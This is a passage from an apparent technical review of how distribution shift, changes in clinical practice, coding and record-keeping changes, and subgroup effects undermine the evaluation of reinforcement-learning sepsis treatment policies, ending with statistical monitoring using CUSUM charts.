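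Kato and colleagues tested their estimators on public classification data, such as satellite images, not on patients. The accuracy of weighting alone varied widely between datasets. One version had a mean squared error of 0.022 in a test on satellite images and 0.576 in a test on vehicles, while the doubly robust version had errors of 0.154 and 0.019 in the same tests. A hospital could not know in advance whether weighting alone would be accurate on its own data.

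### A different response to treatment

The density ratio corrects only for changes in P(s₀). This is enough only if patients in a given state who get a given treatment have the same chance of survival as before. Suppose a better way of giving fluid raises survival among high-risk patients who wait from 55% to 66%. At the 90% mix, waiting with everyone now gives 89.4% survival, slightly more than the 89.3% from treating high-risk patients early. But the estimate for waiting from old records would still be 88.3%, even with perfect weights, because no patient in those records received the new care. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) likewise says that reweighting on patients' features can't recover the treatment effect at another site if the relation between those features and outcomes differs there.

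A population shift can also look like a change in how patients respond to treatment. If the hospital never recorded risk, analysts would see survival after early treatment rise from 77.1% to 84.6% when the mix of patients changed, although the drug worked as before. They couldn't correct for the shift, because the density ratio can only use recorded variables. The assumption of an unchanged response therefore depends on how much the recorded state leaves out, which clinicians are better placed to judge than statisticians.

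A hospital that lacks local evidence can use evidence from other hospitals. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) allow hospitals to differ in their patients, their treatment habits and their outcomes for the same treatment. With these differences, simply pooling all the records biases the estimate. Their method, COPE, groups similar hospitals and then splits the expected reward into two parts. It estimates the part shared by the group from the whole group's records, and predicts the local part with a regression on the target hospital's own data. COPE can estimate the value of a treatment that the target hospital has never used, as long as others in its group have used it.

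That would be valuable after a new drug arrives, but Natsubori and colleagues suggest grouping by average reward, which is a weak point for medicine. Two hospitals can have the same mortality because one has both sicker patients and better care, and they would be poor guides to each other. The method also covers only single decisions, and its real-data test used product-style recommendations instead of treatments.

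### A change in clinicians' habits

If clinicians in the 70% mix begin treating 95% of high-risk patients early, up from 50%, the value of each candidate policy does not change, but survival under the clinicians' own decisions rises from 82.12% to 83.47%. "Always treat early" goes from 0.38 percentage points ahead of the clinicians to 0.97 behind, and the lead of the policy that uses severity falls from 1.78 to 0.43. A published gain over clinicians can therefore shrink just because clinicians have started doing what the policy recommends.

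The new records also need new treatment probabilities. Of 3,000 high-risk patients, 2,850 now get early treatment, and about 1,852 of those survive. An analyst who still assumed a 50% chance of early treatment would count each survivor twice and estimate survival in the high-risk group at 123.5%. Averaging this with the low-risk group's survival gives 100.05%. The weighted form of importance sampling turns that into 78.8%, which is below the true value of 82.5% but plausible enough that an analyst might not notice the error.

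With the correct probabilities, the estimates are still right on average, but the records now contain much less information about waiting. Only 150 high-risk patients now wait, so each carries a weight of 20 when analysts evaluate a policy of waiting. The 95% interval for their survival widens from about 2.5 percentage points either side to about 8, while the true effect of early treatment is 10 points. The 150 may also be unusual, because when nearly everyone gets a treatment, the few who don't often have a reason, such as a decision to limit life support, and the reason may not be in the records.

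Combining old and new records brings back 1,500 high-risk patients who waited, and it works if only the clinicians' habits changed. Suppose instead that better nursing also raised survival by five points for all high-risk patients in the second year, whatever their treatment. Most of those who waited are from the first year, and most of those treated early are from the second. In the combined records, survival is 68.3% with early treatment and 55.5% with waiting. The apparent benefit of early treatment is 12.8 points when the real one is 10, because the difference includes some of the improvement from nursing. Adding the year to the patient state removes this bias but brings back the weight of 20.

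Splitting the records randomly hides these changes because both halves contain the same mix of years. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) therefore recommends splitting by time and by site.

### The 2026 sepsis guideline

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international sepsis guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), replace the 2021 edition and contain 129 statements, 46 of them on topics the panel had not addressed before. ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) highlights additions including blood pressure targets for older adults and the removal of fluid after resuscitation. Several statements concern decisions that sepsis policies make.

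| Panel's position in 2026 | Likely effect on new records |
|---|---|
| Suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kg in the first three hours | Little change, since this continues earlier advice |
| Suggests either liberal or restrictive fluid after that | Clinicians' choices stay varied |
| Suggests a mean arterial pressure of 60–65 mmHg from age 65, and recommends 65 for adults in general | Less vasopressor for some older patients |
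| Suggests starting vasopressors through a peripheral vein instead of waiting for a central line | Earlier first doses where lines caused delay |
| Suggests active fluid removal after the acute phase of septic shock | A different long-term response to early fluid |

The pressure target shows how a guideline can shift practice for one group only. If a 70-year-old on norepinephrine has a mean pressure of 62 mmHg, a clinician aiming for 65 might raise the dose, while one following the new range can leave it unchanged. After the change, analysts need to estimate clinicians' choices separately for older patients. They also need to check the reward, because a reward that gives points for higher pressure would score raising the dose above leaving it unchanged.

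Fluid removal is a harder problem. The usual 25-action policy chooses how much fluid to give and has no action for removing it. If more patients now receive diuretics once they have stabilised, excess fluid from the first day may do less harm than it did to patients in the training records. That would be a change in how patients respond to fluid, so neither new treatment probabilities nor density ratios would correct for it. The developers would have to add fluid removal to the actions, or at least record it in the state, and then wait for outcomes.

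By contrast, fluid after the first 30 mL per kg is a good subject for off-policy evaluation, because doctors still disagree about it. *Sepsis* notes that two large trials, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive fluid and the comparison strategies. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* explains that the panel gives no volume target for this stage. Hospitals will probably keep treating similar patients differently, which preserves overlap. A firm recommendation reduces overlap. The panel recommends norepinephrine over dopamine with high certainty, so records will contain fewer and fewer patients on dopamine.

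Developers should work from the guideline's own recommendations and then from local data. ICU Management & Practice (2026) summarises the new guideline as favouring earlier vasopressors, but the panel's wording is more cautious. The panel still suggests giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if low blood pressure persists, and says that giving both at once may be justified case by case in unstable shock. Reviewers also disagree about the evidence. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* treats the general benefit of starting early as settled, while *Sepsis* points out that a significant effect on mortality has not been established. Clinicians who read these sources will change their habits by different amounts and at different times, so a new guideline is a reason to check local data for a practice shift, but its date does not show when or how much practice changed.

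Refitting a policy after such a shift can also change the doses that its actions represent. Pei and colleagues set the boundaries between their non-zero dose levels at the quartiles of the doses in the training records, as the AI Clinician's developers did. If clinicians start to use smaller doses, applying the same rule to newer records gives lower boundaries. "Level 3" would then cover different doses before and after the refit, so comparing the two versions by level would be misleading.

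### Moving a policy or a model to another hospital

Moving a policy to a new hospital is a severe test because the patients, the clinical practice and the response to treatment can all change at once. In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020) learned a sepsis policy from MIMIC, an American database, and applied it to AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch one. Off-policy evaluation estimated that the policy would outperform the physicians in both databases, although the patients and their treatment differed markedly between the two. Like the AI Clinician, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave.

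Those differences are large. In the cohorts of *Generalisability of DL-based early warning in the ICU* (2023), 65% of MIMIC admissions were to medical intensive care units, while 72% of Amsterdam admissions were to surgical units. The median stay was 48 hours in MIMIC and 24 hours in the European databases. A policy that makes a decision every four hours would therefore make about twelve decisions for a typical American patient and six for a European one.

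The estimated advantage also held in the second country, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement between databases rules out errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they share. Sicker patients get more fluid in both countries, so if the records capture severity imperfectly, fluid will look harmful in both databases, and a policy that gives less of it will score well in both for the same wrong reason.

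Zhao adds that a policy is harder to move to a new place than a prediction model. Both have to be accurate for the patients there, but a policy also has to be right about the states those patients reach after it changes their treatment. The more it departs from local practice, the fewer of those states anyone has seen. When testing a policy, Zhao would vary the hospital and also factors such as staffing, protocols and available treatments.

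*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of ways to transfer a model to a new setting. It used 216,536 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss database HiRID. The models predicted the onset of sepsis but did not recommend treatments.

They first compared the databases on 48 measurements that change during a stay. Between the two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, 29 measurements had highly significant differences on all four summary statistics, compared with 18 and 19 for the two pairs that included HiRID, the Swiss database. But only seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the American databases, compared with 18 between MIMIC-IV and HiRID and 16 between eICU and HiRID. With this many patients, even a trivial difference can be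 statistically significant, so a hospital checking whether its population has shifted should look at the size of the differences.

Tranchellini and colleagues scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who won't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One type of neural network, trained on MIMIC-IV and moved to HiRID unchanged, scored 0.676. The same type trained on all the local data scored 0.748, but with only 5% of the local data it scored 0.567. The best strategy depended on how many local stays were available:

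| Local stays | Strategies that did best |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining the imported model on local data, then pooling both hospitals' data |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Supervised domain adaptation, which trains on both and aligns the patterns in their measurements |
| 32,000 or more | Pooling, retraining, or training on local data alone, depending on the model and the measure |

Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier work, consistently did worse than the best alternatives.

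Developers of treatment policies can conclude that an imported model usually needs local data, and that the amount of data should decide the method. The ranking of methods may not carry over to treatment policies, because hospital records show whether each patient developed sepsis but not what a different dose would have done. Pooling data from two hospitals also creates the same problem as combining two years of data. If one hospital treats early and has better nursing, early treatment will look more effective than it is. Domain adaptation could also hide differences in severity that a policy relies on, if it makes patients from two hospitals look alike when one group is sicker.

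Most hospitals would fall in the smallest category, like the Beijing hospital where Pei and colleagues reused their system. They refitted its numerical parts there, so the result is evidence about a partly new policy, not about how well the original transfers.

### What the average hides

A policy can improve average outcomes while harming a small group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority, and a candidate policy raises survival by two percentage points among the other 9,500 but lowers it by ten among the 500. It prevents 190 deaths in the first group and causes 50 in the second, so a study would show an average gain of 1.4 points. If the minority's share of patients later grows beyond one in six, the average gain becomes a loss, even though the policy and its effects on each group are the same. Checking results by group is therefore also a way to anticipate the effect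 of a population shift.

The obstacle is the number of usable records. If clinicians had given the candidate's treatment to only 4% of the 500, that would leave 20 patients, each with a weight of 25. With survival near 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the group would extend about 17 points either way, so a ten-point drop in survival could easily go unnoticed. Analysts have to calculate the effective sample size within each group because it isn't a fixed share of the total. Under "always treat early" in the original example, the effective sample size is 1,400 for low-risk patients and 1,500 for high-risk patients, but only 2,439 for everyone together, because the weights are equal within each group but differ between them.

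Real policies often start from much less evidence. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* describes a policy for dosing a sedative used in intensive care. Weighted importance sampling had an effective sample size of only 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions in the internal test, and 8 out of 274 in another cohort. In the internal test, the policy's estimated value was −0.475, with an interval from −3.197 to 1.222, compared with 0.283 for the clinicians. Fitted Q-evaluation instead favored the policy, at 0.390 compared with −0.051 for the clinicians. Because these data can't show whether the policy helps patients overall, they are very unlikely to show whether it helps women or older patients.

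Fitted Q-evaluation will still produce a precise-looking number for each group. Zhang and colleagues split their steroid results by severity and found almost the same advantage in every severity group (0.092 to 0.099 in MIMIC-IV and 0.107 to 0.117 in eICU). The benefit may be that uniform, or the similarity could come from using one fitted model for all the values, since such a model tends to fill gaps in a small group with patterns from the other groups. Reporting how many patients in each group actually received the policy's treatment would help readers choose between these explanations.

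Equal treatment rates between groups don't guarantee enough overlap either. In the Korean stroke registry used in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, clinicians prescribed a statin at discharge to between 87% and 92% of patients in every combination of age and sex, but only 22% of all patients had an estimated chance of a statin between 10% and 90%. For most of the others, in every group, the records provide little evidence about the choice the clinicians didn't make.

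Scarce evidence can also perpetuate itself. Zhao warns that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the observed benefit, which then seems to justify giving it even fewer. Conservative Q-learning could create the same cycle with treatments because it penalizes rare actions. If doctors seldom gave a drug to one group, the policy will tend to withhold it from that group too, and the next set of records will contain even fewer examples.

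Whether a policy serves a group well depends on how it compares with usual care in that group. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) gives average returns by age, sex and race with confidence intervals, and men had significantly lower returns than women. The policy may serve men badly, or the men may only have been at higher risk to begin with. The analysis also counted everyone of unknown sex as male, so part of the difference may come from patients whose sex was not recorded.

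## What happens when coding and record-keeping change?

A hospital can change how it records care without changing the care. A treatment policy may then receive different inputs for the same patient, and its developers may count different patients, treatments and outcomes when they evaluate it.

*EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis treatment model, treats a patient as ventilated if the oxygen device entry contains the letters "vent". Otherwise, it caps the lung part of the SOFA organ-failure score at 2 out of 4. If a hospital changed its device names to ones without "vent", the lung score of a ventilated patient with the worst lung function would drop from 4 to 2. The model also adds up only the parts of the score that are available, so a broken laboratory feed could make patients look less ill.

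The patients a policy learns from (its cohort) can change too. *EHR-MPC* selects patients by diagnosis codes, so new coding rules can change who counts as having sepsis. Sun and Tang instead apply the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require both infection and organ failure.

Actions depend on how staff record doses. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides recorded doses into 25 actions by percentile. Suppose new software starts to count the fluid in which nurses dissolve drugs. The recorded dose for a patient who received 480 mL by drip and 60 mL with antibiotics would rise from 480 mL to 540 mL, crossing a boundary between two of Sun and Tang's dose levels. Recomputing the percentiles would also move the boundaries, as it can after a practice shift.

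A change in record-keeping can alter the reward as well as the recorded action. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its reward from the SOFA score, which rates circulation partly by vasopressor dose. An unnoticed change in the unit for that dose would alter both the recorded treatment and the reward.

### When low-risk patients get a high-risk label

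In the two-group sepsis example, suppose a new coding rule leads staff to record 20% of low-risk patients as high-risk. Clinicians still recognise each patient's true risk and treat as before. The recorded high-risk group grows from 3,000 to 4,400, of whom 1,400 are really low-risk. The true survival rates in this mixed group are:

Early: (3,000 × 65% + 1,400 × 90%) / 4,400 = 73.0%

Waiting: (3,000 × 55% + 1,400 × 92%) / 4,400 = 66.8%

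The benefit of early treatment among patients recorded as high-risk has fallen from 10 points to about 6.2, although no patient or treatment has changed.

An analyst with only the new records would not find even the 6.2-point benefit, because early treatment now appears to lower survival by 1.9 points. Of the 1,780 patients in the mixed group who got early treatment, 68.9% survived, against 70.8% of the 2,620 who waited. This happens because the label now covers patients of different severity, and clinicians treat half of the truly high-risk patients early but only a fifth of the relabelled ones.

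| | Before relabelling | After, true value | After, estimated from new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of early treatment in the recorded high-risk group | +10.0 points | +6.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Survival if only recorded high-risk patients get early treatment | 83.9% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Survival if everyone waits | 80.9% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

In this example, the existing policy now treats 1,400 low-risk patients early, which causes 28 more deaths per 10,000 patients. It still does better than the clinicians' 82.1%, but it appears slightly worse than them in the new records. A hospital that refitted the policy on those records would choose to wait with everyone, causing another 272 deaths, almost ten times as many as the coding change caused.

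Treating the change as a population shift doesn't help either. The high-risk share appears to have risen from 30% to 44%. If the analyst reweights the old records to match, the estimate for the existing policy is 80.1%, which is 3.5 points too low.

### Sepsis in billing codes and in clinical data

In the example, recorded survival among high-risk patients rises from 60% to 70% because the group now includes healthier people. Something similar happened to American sepsis statistics. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Chanu Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of counting sepsis in 7.8 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2014. One used billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock, and the other used blood cultures, several days of antibiotics and signs of organ failure.

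| Change per year | Billing codes | Clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Deaths in hospital among sepsis patients | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Deaths or discharges to hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% (not significant) |

Growth of 10.3% a year compounds to 63% over five years. This happened partly because hospitals had become more likely to use the codes. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. Rhee and colleagues think the newly coded patients included milder cases, which would also make mortality appear to fall.

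Discharges to hospice, where patients receive end-of-life care, rose by 6.3% a year (bottom row of the table). A reward for leaving hospital alive counts those patients as successes, so a policy's score could improve because more patients die in hospice instead of in hospital. The AI Clinician's 90-day survival reward is less affected by this problem.

Developers can't apply a standard correction for "more coding over time", because the incidence recorded in codes sometimes falls. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that incidence rose by 2.8% a year in clinical data from 2009 to 2018 but fell by 4.0% a year by explicit codes. Codes also tend to pick out sicker patients. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, codes identified only 34.4% of the severe sepsis that reviewers found in patient charts, and hospital mortality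 was 41.9% in the coded cases against 27.8% in the reviewed ones. The intervals for those two rates overlap, but a policy trained on coded cases may be based on little data about milder sepsis.

England provides a sharper test because its coding rules changed on known dates. In April 2017, national guidance told coders to list sepsis as the main diagnosis when, for instance, pneumonia had led to it. A year later, new guidance left the order to clinical judgement. Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports*, followed the results:

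| Year from April | Admissions with sepsis as main diagnosis | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 71,400 | 17.8% |
| 2017 | 179,760 | 16.8% |
| 2018 | 135,140 | 15.7% |
| 2019 | 122,870 | 16.2% |

Monthly sepsis admissions jumped from 8,335 in March 2017 to 13,470 in April. Of the 126 other conditions that Atkin and colleagues tracked in these patients, 111 became significantly more or less common. The usual remedy is to adjust for patients' other illnesses, but this is unreliable here because the records of those illnesses come from the same coding process. Some hospitals had started sepsis improvement programmes at about the same time, and Atkin and colleagues could not separate any one hospital's improvement from the national change.

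Clinical criteria are steadier than codes, but they can drift too. When Rhee and colleagues counted high lactate as a sign of organ failure, incidence rose by 3.5% a year, probably because doctors were ordering more lactate tests. The researchers therefore left lactate out of their main trend. Starting a vasopressor also counts as a sign of organ failure, so earlier use of these drugs could bring less severely ill patients into the cohort.

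Definitions of sepsis have changed too. *Rising rates of sepsis in England* (Allen, Bechman and colleagues, 2025) lists major revisions in 1991, 2001 and 2016, any of which could have affected the long rise in recorded cases. Even with a fixed definition, people may disagree about when sepsis began. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases. Sun and Tang's patient records run from up to 28 hours before onset to 52 hours after it, so moving the onset would change which treatment decisions their policy learns from.

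### From ICD-9 to ICD-10, and next to ICD-11

In October 2015, the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Few researchers use so many codes directly. Most rely on software that groups them into broader categories, and this grouping caused much of the disruption.

Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people a month. In two of the three systems for grouping diagnoses, about 16% of categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch to ICD-10. In one system, recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose 92.4%, while diabetes without complications fell 19.1%. ICD-10 has single codes that link diabetes to conditions such as low blood sugar, which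 coders had previously entered separately. Recorded heart attacks rose 131.5% in the same system because it began to include a type it had previously put in another category. Another system had always included that type, and its heart attack rate hardly changed.

A diabetes policy that used "has complications" as an input could therefore have changed its advice for many patients overnight, depending on which grouping software the hospital ran.

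The next changeover is already under way, since the World Health Organization now updates only ICD-11. In *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision*, Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024) translated patients' codes into ICD-11 and recalculated the Elixhauser index, which summarizes a patient's other illnesses. They used MIMIC-IV, the Boston database behind several of the policies described earlier. The average index rose from 6.52 to 7.44 for patients first coded in ICD-10, and from 5.40 to 7.39 for those first coded in ICD-9. Sepsis policies that follow the AI Clinician's data processing can include Elixhauser information in the patient state. Some of the increase may come from the translation itself, and coders working directly in ICD-11 might produce different scores.

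### A new equation for the same blood test

Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The result, called eGFR, guides the dose of many drugs. A widely used 2009 equation gave Black patients a value 16% higher than other patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level. The 2021 equation that replaced it does not include race.

Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, ran both equations on the same creatinine results from 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. The median eGFR fell by 8 points in Black adults and rose by 4 in others. The number of people with moderate or worse chronic kidney disease rose by 58.1% among Black adults and fell by 30.4% among others.

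Oliver and colleagues list a kidney-function threshold of 30 for adjusting metformin, a common diabetes drug. Their counts imply that 18% more Black adults and 26% fewer others would fall below it. A policy that withheld metformin below 30 would change its advice in opposite directions for the two groups, even though no one's kidney function had changed.

Laboratories switched equations at different times. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, an opinion article that opposes the new equation, reports that 30% of clinical laboratories had adopted it by March 2022. By late October, it accounted for 70% of recent results in one large US database. Records from that year contain results from both equations, and the date alone doesn't show which one produced a value.

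Recalculating every value with the new equation makes the records consistent, but not necessarily accurate. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* compared equations with measured kidney function in England and found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in white participants. It found no evidence of such a difference for equations that also used cystatin C, another blood marker.

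### A new record system inside MIMIC

The hospital that supplies data for the MIMIC databases replaced its intensive care record system in 2008. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and other measurements also got new codes. The public MIMIC-III data span the change but omit the real dates to protect patients, so most researchers can't test a model on data from later years.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the year each patient was treated and trained models to predict death in intensive care. They retrained each model every year on all earlier data. With the raw codes as inputs, the random forest model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29. After experts grouped 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, for example by combining the two codes for heart rate, the largest drop was 0.06.

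Even with annual retraining, most models that used raw codes did not recover quickly after record-keeping changed, and one needed about two years of new data before it began to recover. Splitting the records randomly into training and test sets also hid much of the loss in performance. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split, but averaged 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it on later years.

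These were prediction models, and sepsis policies usually take named measurements such as heart rate instead of raw codes, so they may not see the same drop of 0.29. But someone has to build and maintain the mapping from codes to names, and each new record system can break it.

### Checks around a changeover

Coding the same records under the old and new rules shows the effect of a change most clearly. If a hospital did this for 500 low-risk patients in the two-group example, about 100 would get a different label. Software can translate codes for a whole database, as Nikiema and colleagues did, but it can't reproduce the judgement needed to follow England's 2018 guidance. For a change like that, coders need to code a sample of charts under each rule.

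A hospital can recalculate a calculated input, such as eGFR, from the raw measurements. Converting old eGFR records to the 2021 equation is easier than converting new ones to the 2009 equation. The 2021 equation needs only creatinine, age and sex, while the 2009 equation also needs race, which was missing for 23.7% of the adults in Oliver and colleagues' full dataset.

Comparing cohorts from before and after the changeover date can reveal unexpected changes. Ellis and colleagues fitted a line to each diagnosis over 96 months, adjusted for seasons, and tested for a jump or a new slope in October 2015. A hospital could run the same test on its policy's inputs, dose levels and outcomes. A sudden jump in diagnoses, with no jump in laboratory results or drug orders, suggests a change in coding. The comparison is less conclusive when a new treatment protocol starts in the same month.

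Errors can also enter when software converts records from one format to another. *EHR2Trace* (2026) automatically checks converted records against their sources, including patient identity, timing and the translation of terms. Its developers tested the system by deliberately inserting faults, which is a sensible precaution for any hospital that relies on such checks.

To check separately whether the policy's advice has changed, the hospital can run the policy on the same patients with their data recorded the old way and the new way, then count the recommendations that differ. In the two-group example, 1,400 of 10,000 recommendations would change, all from waiting to early treatment.

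Changing the equation that estimates kidney function can affect some treatment policies more than others, so each policy needs to be rerun with the new equation to count the recommendations that change. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation of dosing rules for ten cancer drugs in 340 Black patients. Removing the race term from the 2009 equation changed the recommendation for up to 18% of them, depending on the drug. By contrast, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that the 2021 equation had little effect on diabetes drug recommendations in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones. Clinicians still need to review the changed recommendations, because even a small number can include dangerous errors.

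### Remapping or retraining?

Remapping is enough if the hospital can rebuild the old input from the new record and a replay then changes almost no recommendations. Heart rate in MIMIC is an easy case, and many chronic diagnoses may be too. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* found that, with mapped codes, most conditions were about as common after the switch to ICD-10 as before, though mental health and substance use diagnoses fell sharply. The replay is still necessary because totals can stay similar when some patients gain a diagnosis and others lose it.

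A hospital needs to retrain its policy when it can't recover the old distinction, or when it intends to keep an input's new meaning. The change to the kidney equation is manageable because developers can recalculate eGFR throughout the old records and retrain on all of them. The relabelled sepsis patients are harder to handle. If the hospital still has the measurements behind the old risk groups, it can rebuild those groups and keep the policy. If not, it has to find other measures of severity before retraining, because retraining on the new label alone produces a policy of waiting with every patient.

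Some methods aim to keep models reliable when coding changes. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, combined summaries of models from earlier periods, and their suicide-risk predictions stayed more stable across coding transitions. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* used three months of records collected after the ICD-10 switch to reweight older data for predicting heart failure and stroke. Both methods are for prediction models. In the two-group example, reweighting by the recorded label made the estimate of a treatment policy's value worse.

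Changes to how doses are recorded need a further check, because a policy's output becomes an order for a patient. Suppose the new fluid total includes the liquid used to dissolve drugs and the old total did not. A recommendation of 500 mL learned from the old records then refers to a different amount of fluid than 500 mL in the new ones. The hospital has to convert the recommendation as well as the inputs. Retraining on a mixture of old and new totals would not do this.

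## How can a hospital tell that a policy no longer fits?

A hospital can prepare for a new coding rule because the rule has a start date. Most other changes come without notice, so staff have to detect them from the patients who arrive, the treatments clinicians choose and the outcomes that follow. A change in the patients can show up within days, but 90-day mortality takes at least three months to measure.

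### Early and late signals

The times in this table are rough and assume a busy unit.

| What to monitor | Time until a change shows | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible input values | Minutes to hours | A broken data feed or a new unit of measurement |
| Mix of patients | Days to weeks | A population shift or a coding shift |
| Share of patients unlike the training data | Days to weeks | Advice with little evidence behind it |
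| Clinicians' treatment probabilities | Weeks | A practice shift |
| Agreement and override rates | Days to weeks | A fault that clinicians have noticed, or fatigue |
| Blood pressure, lactate or glucose after treatment | Hours for one patient, weeks for a trend | A different response to treatment |
| Deaths and complications | Months, or years in chronic disease | Worse care, sicker patients or a change in recording |

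Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) that a hospital can chart a model's inputs even when outcomes are slow to arrive. In the two-group sepsis example, if the share of low-risk patients rises from 70% to 90%, the next 100 patients include about 10 high-risk ones instead of 30, a change that is easy to notice. With that mix of patients, "always treat early" is 0.94 points worse than the clinicians' own decisions. A trial would need about 19,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that loss directly.

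But a change in inputs is weak evidence of harm. The policy that treats only high-risk patients early outperforms the clinicians at any mix of patients, so the same change would be no cause for concern under that policy. Charting many inputs also produces false alarms. If each of Sun and Tang's 38 measurements independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, there would be at least one false alarm in about one month out of three.

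An unusual patient is most concerning when the policy also recommends a treatment that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. A hospital can count such recommendations each week. To define "rarely", it could use a threshold of 20 past uses, as Alif and colleagues did in their simulator.

Analysts should compare how often clinicians treat similar patients over time, because a change in the overall treatment rate may only reflect a new mix of patients. Thirty high-risk patients are enough to detect a shift in practice as large as the earlier one, when the share treated early rose from 50% to 95%.

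Override rates are harder to interpret. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026) found rates of 12% to 38% in the four studies that reported them. The rate also depends on what counts as an override. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, it would have been above 70% if every departure from the exact plan had counted. A change from the usual rate is more informative than the rate itself, but it can have several causes. Clinicians may have noticed a fault, or they may be tired of the alerts. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends separating overrides by specialty and seniority. If senior specialists reject most of the advice and junior doctors accept most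 of it, the policy may have faults that only experienced doctors recognise.

Blood pressure and glucose change within hours of treatment, so a hospital can use them to detect early that patients are responding differently, but neither can replace survival as the final measure.

Outcome data can arrive late. Bavarian hospitals have until the end of February to report the previous year's cases. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) write in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that up to a year and a half can pass between an event and the response.

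### A cumulative sum chart

If a hospital investigated every month with a high death rate, it would often be investigating chance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up evidence from one patient to the next, and signals an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a version that allows for each patient's risk:

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ)

mₜ = log[1 / (1 − pₜ + R × pₜ)] if patient *t* survives

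mₜ = log[R / (1 − pₜ + R × pₜ)] if patient *t* dies

Xₜ is the running total, which starts at zero, and pₜ is the patient's expected probability of death. R is the increase in the odds of death that the chart is designed to detect, often a doubling (R = 2). Because the total never falls below zero, a long run of good results can't mask a later deterioration.

If a hospital uses the policy that treats only high-risk patients early, the scores are:

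| | Expected risk of death | Score if the patient survives | Score if the patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, waits | 8% | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| High-risk, treated early | 35% | −0.30 | +0.39 |

A low-risk patient's death adds more because it is less expected.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. In simulations by Steiner and Woodall with 5% mortality, a limit of 2.9 gave about one false alarm per 1,300 patients. By a standard approximation, the chart would then take about 130 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death. Raising the limit to 3.9 would reduce false alarms to about one per 3,900 patients, but detection would take about 180 patients, so about 50 more patients would receive worse care before the chart signaled.

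Smaller deteriorations take much longer to detect. When Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in mortality from 10% to 12.5% after the hundredth patient, only 12% of charts were above the limit 100 patients later.

Hubig and colleagues prefer to set the limit by the chance of a false alarm over a fixed number of patients, such as a year's admissions. They simulate many years of normal results, record the highest total in each, and choose a limit that only a small share of those years exceed, such as 1%. The medium-sized hospitals in their study had 42 patients a year for a given measure of quality. At that rate, a hospital would need about three years to see 130 patients, so small hospitals that use the same version of a policy would do better to pool their results.

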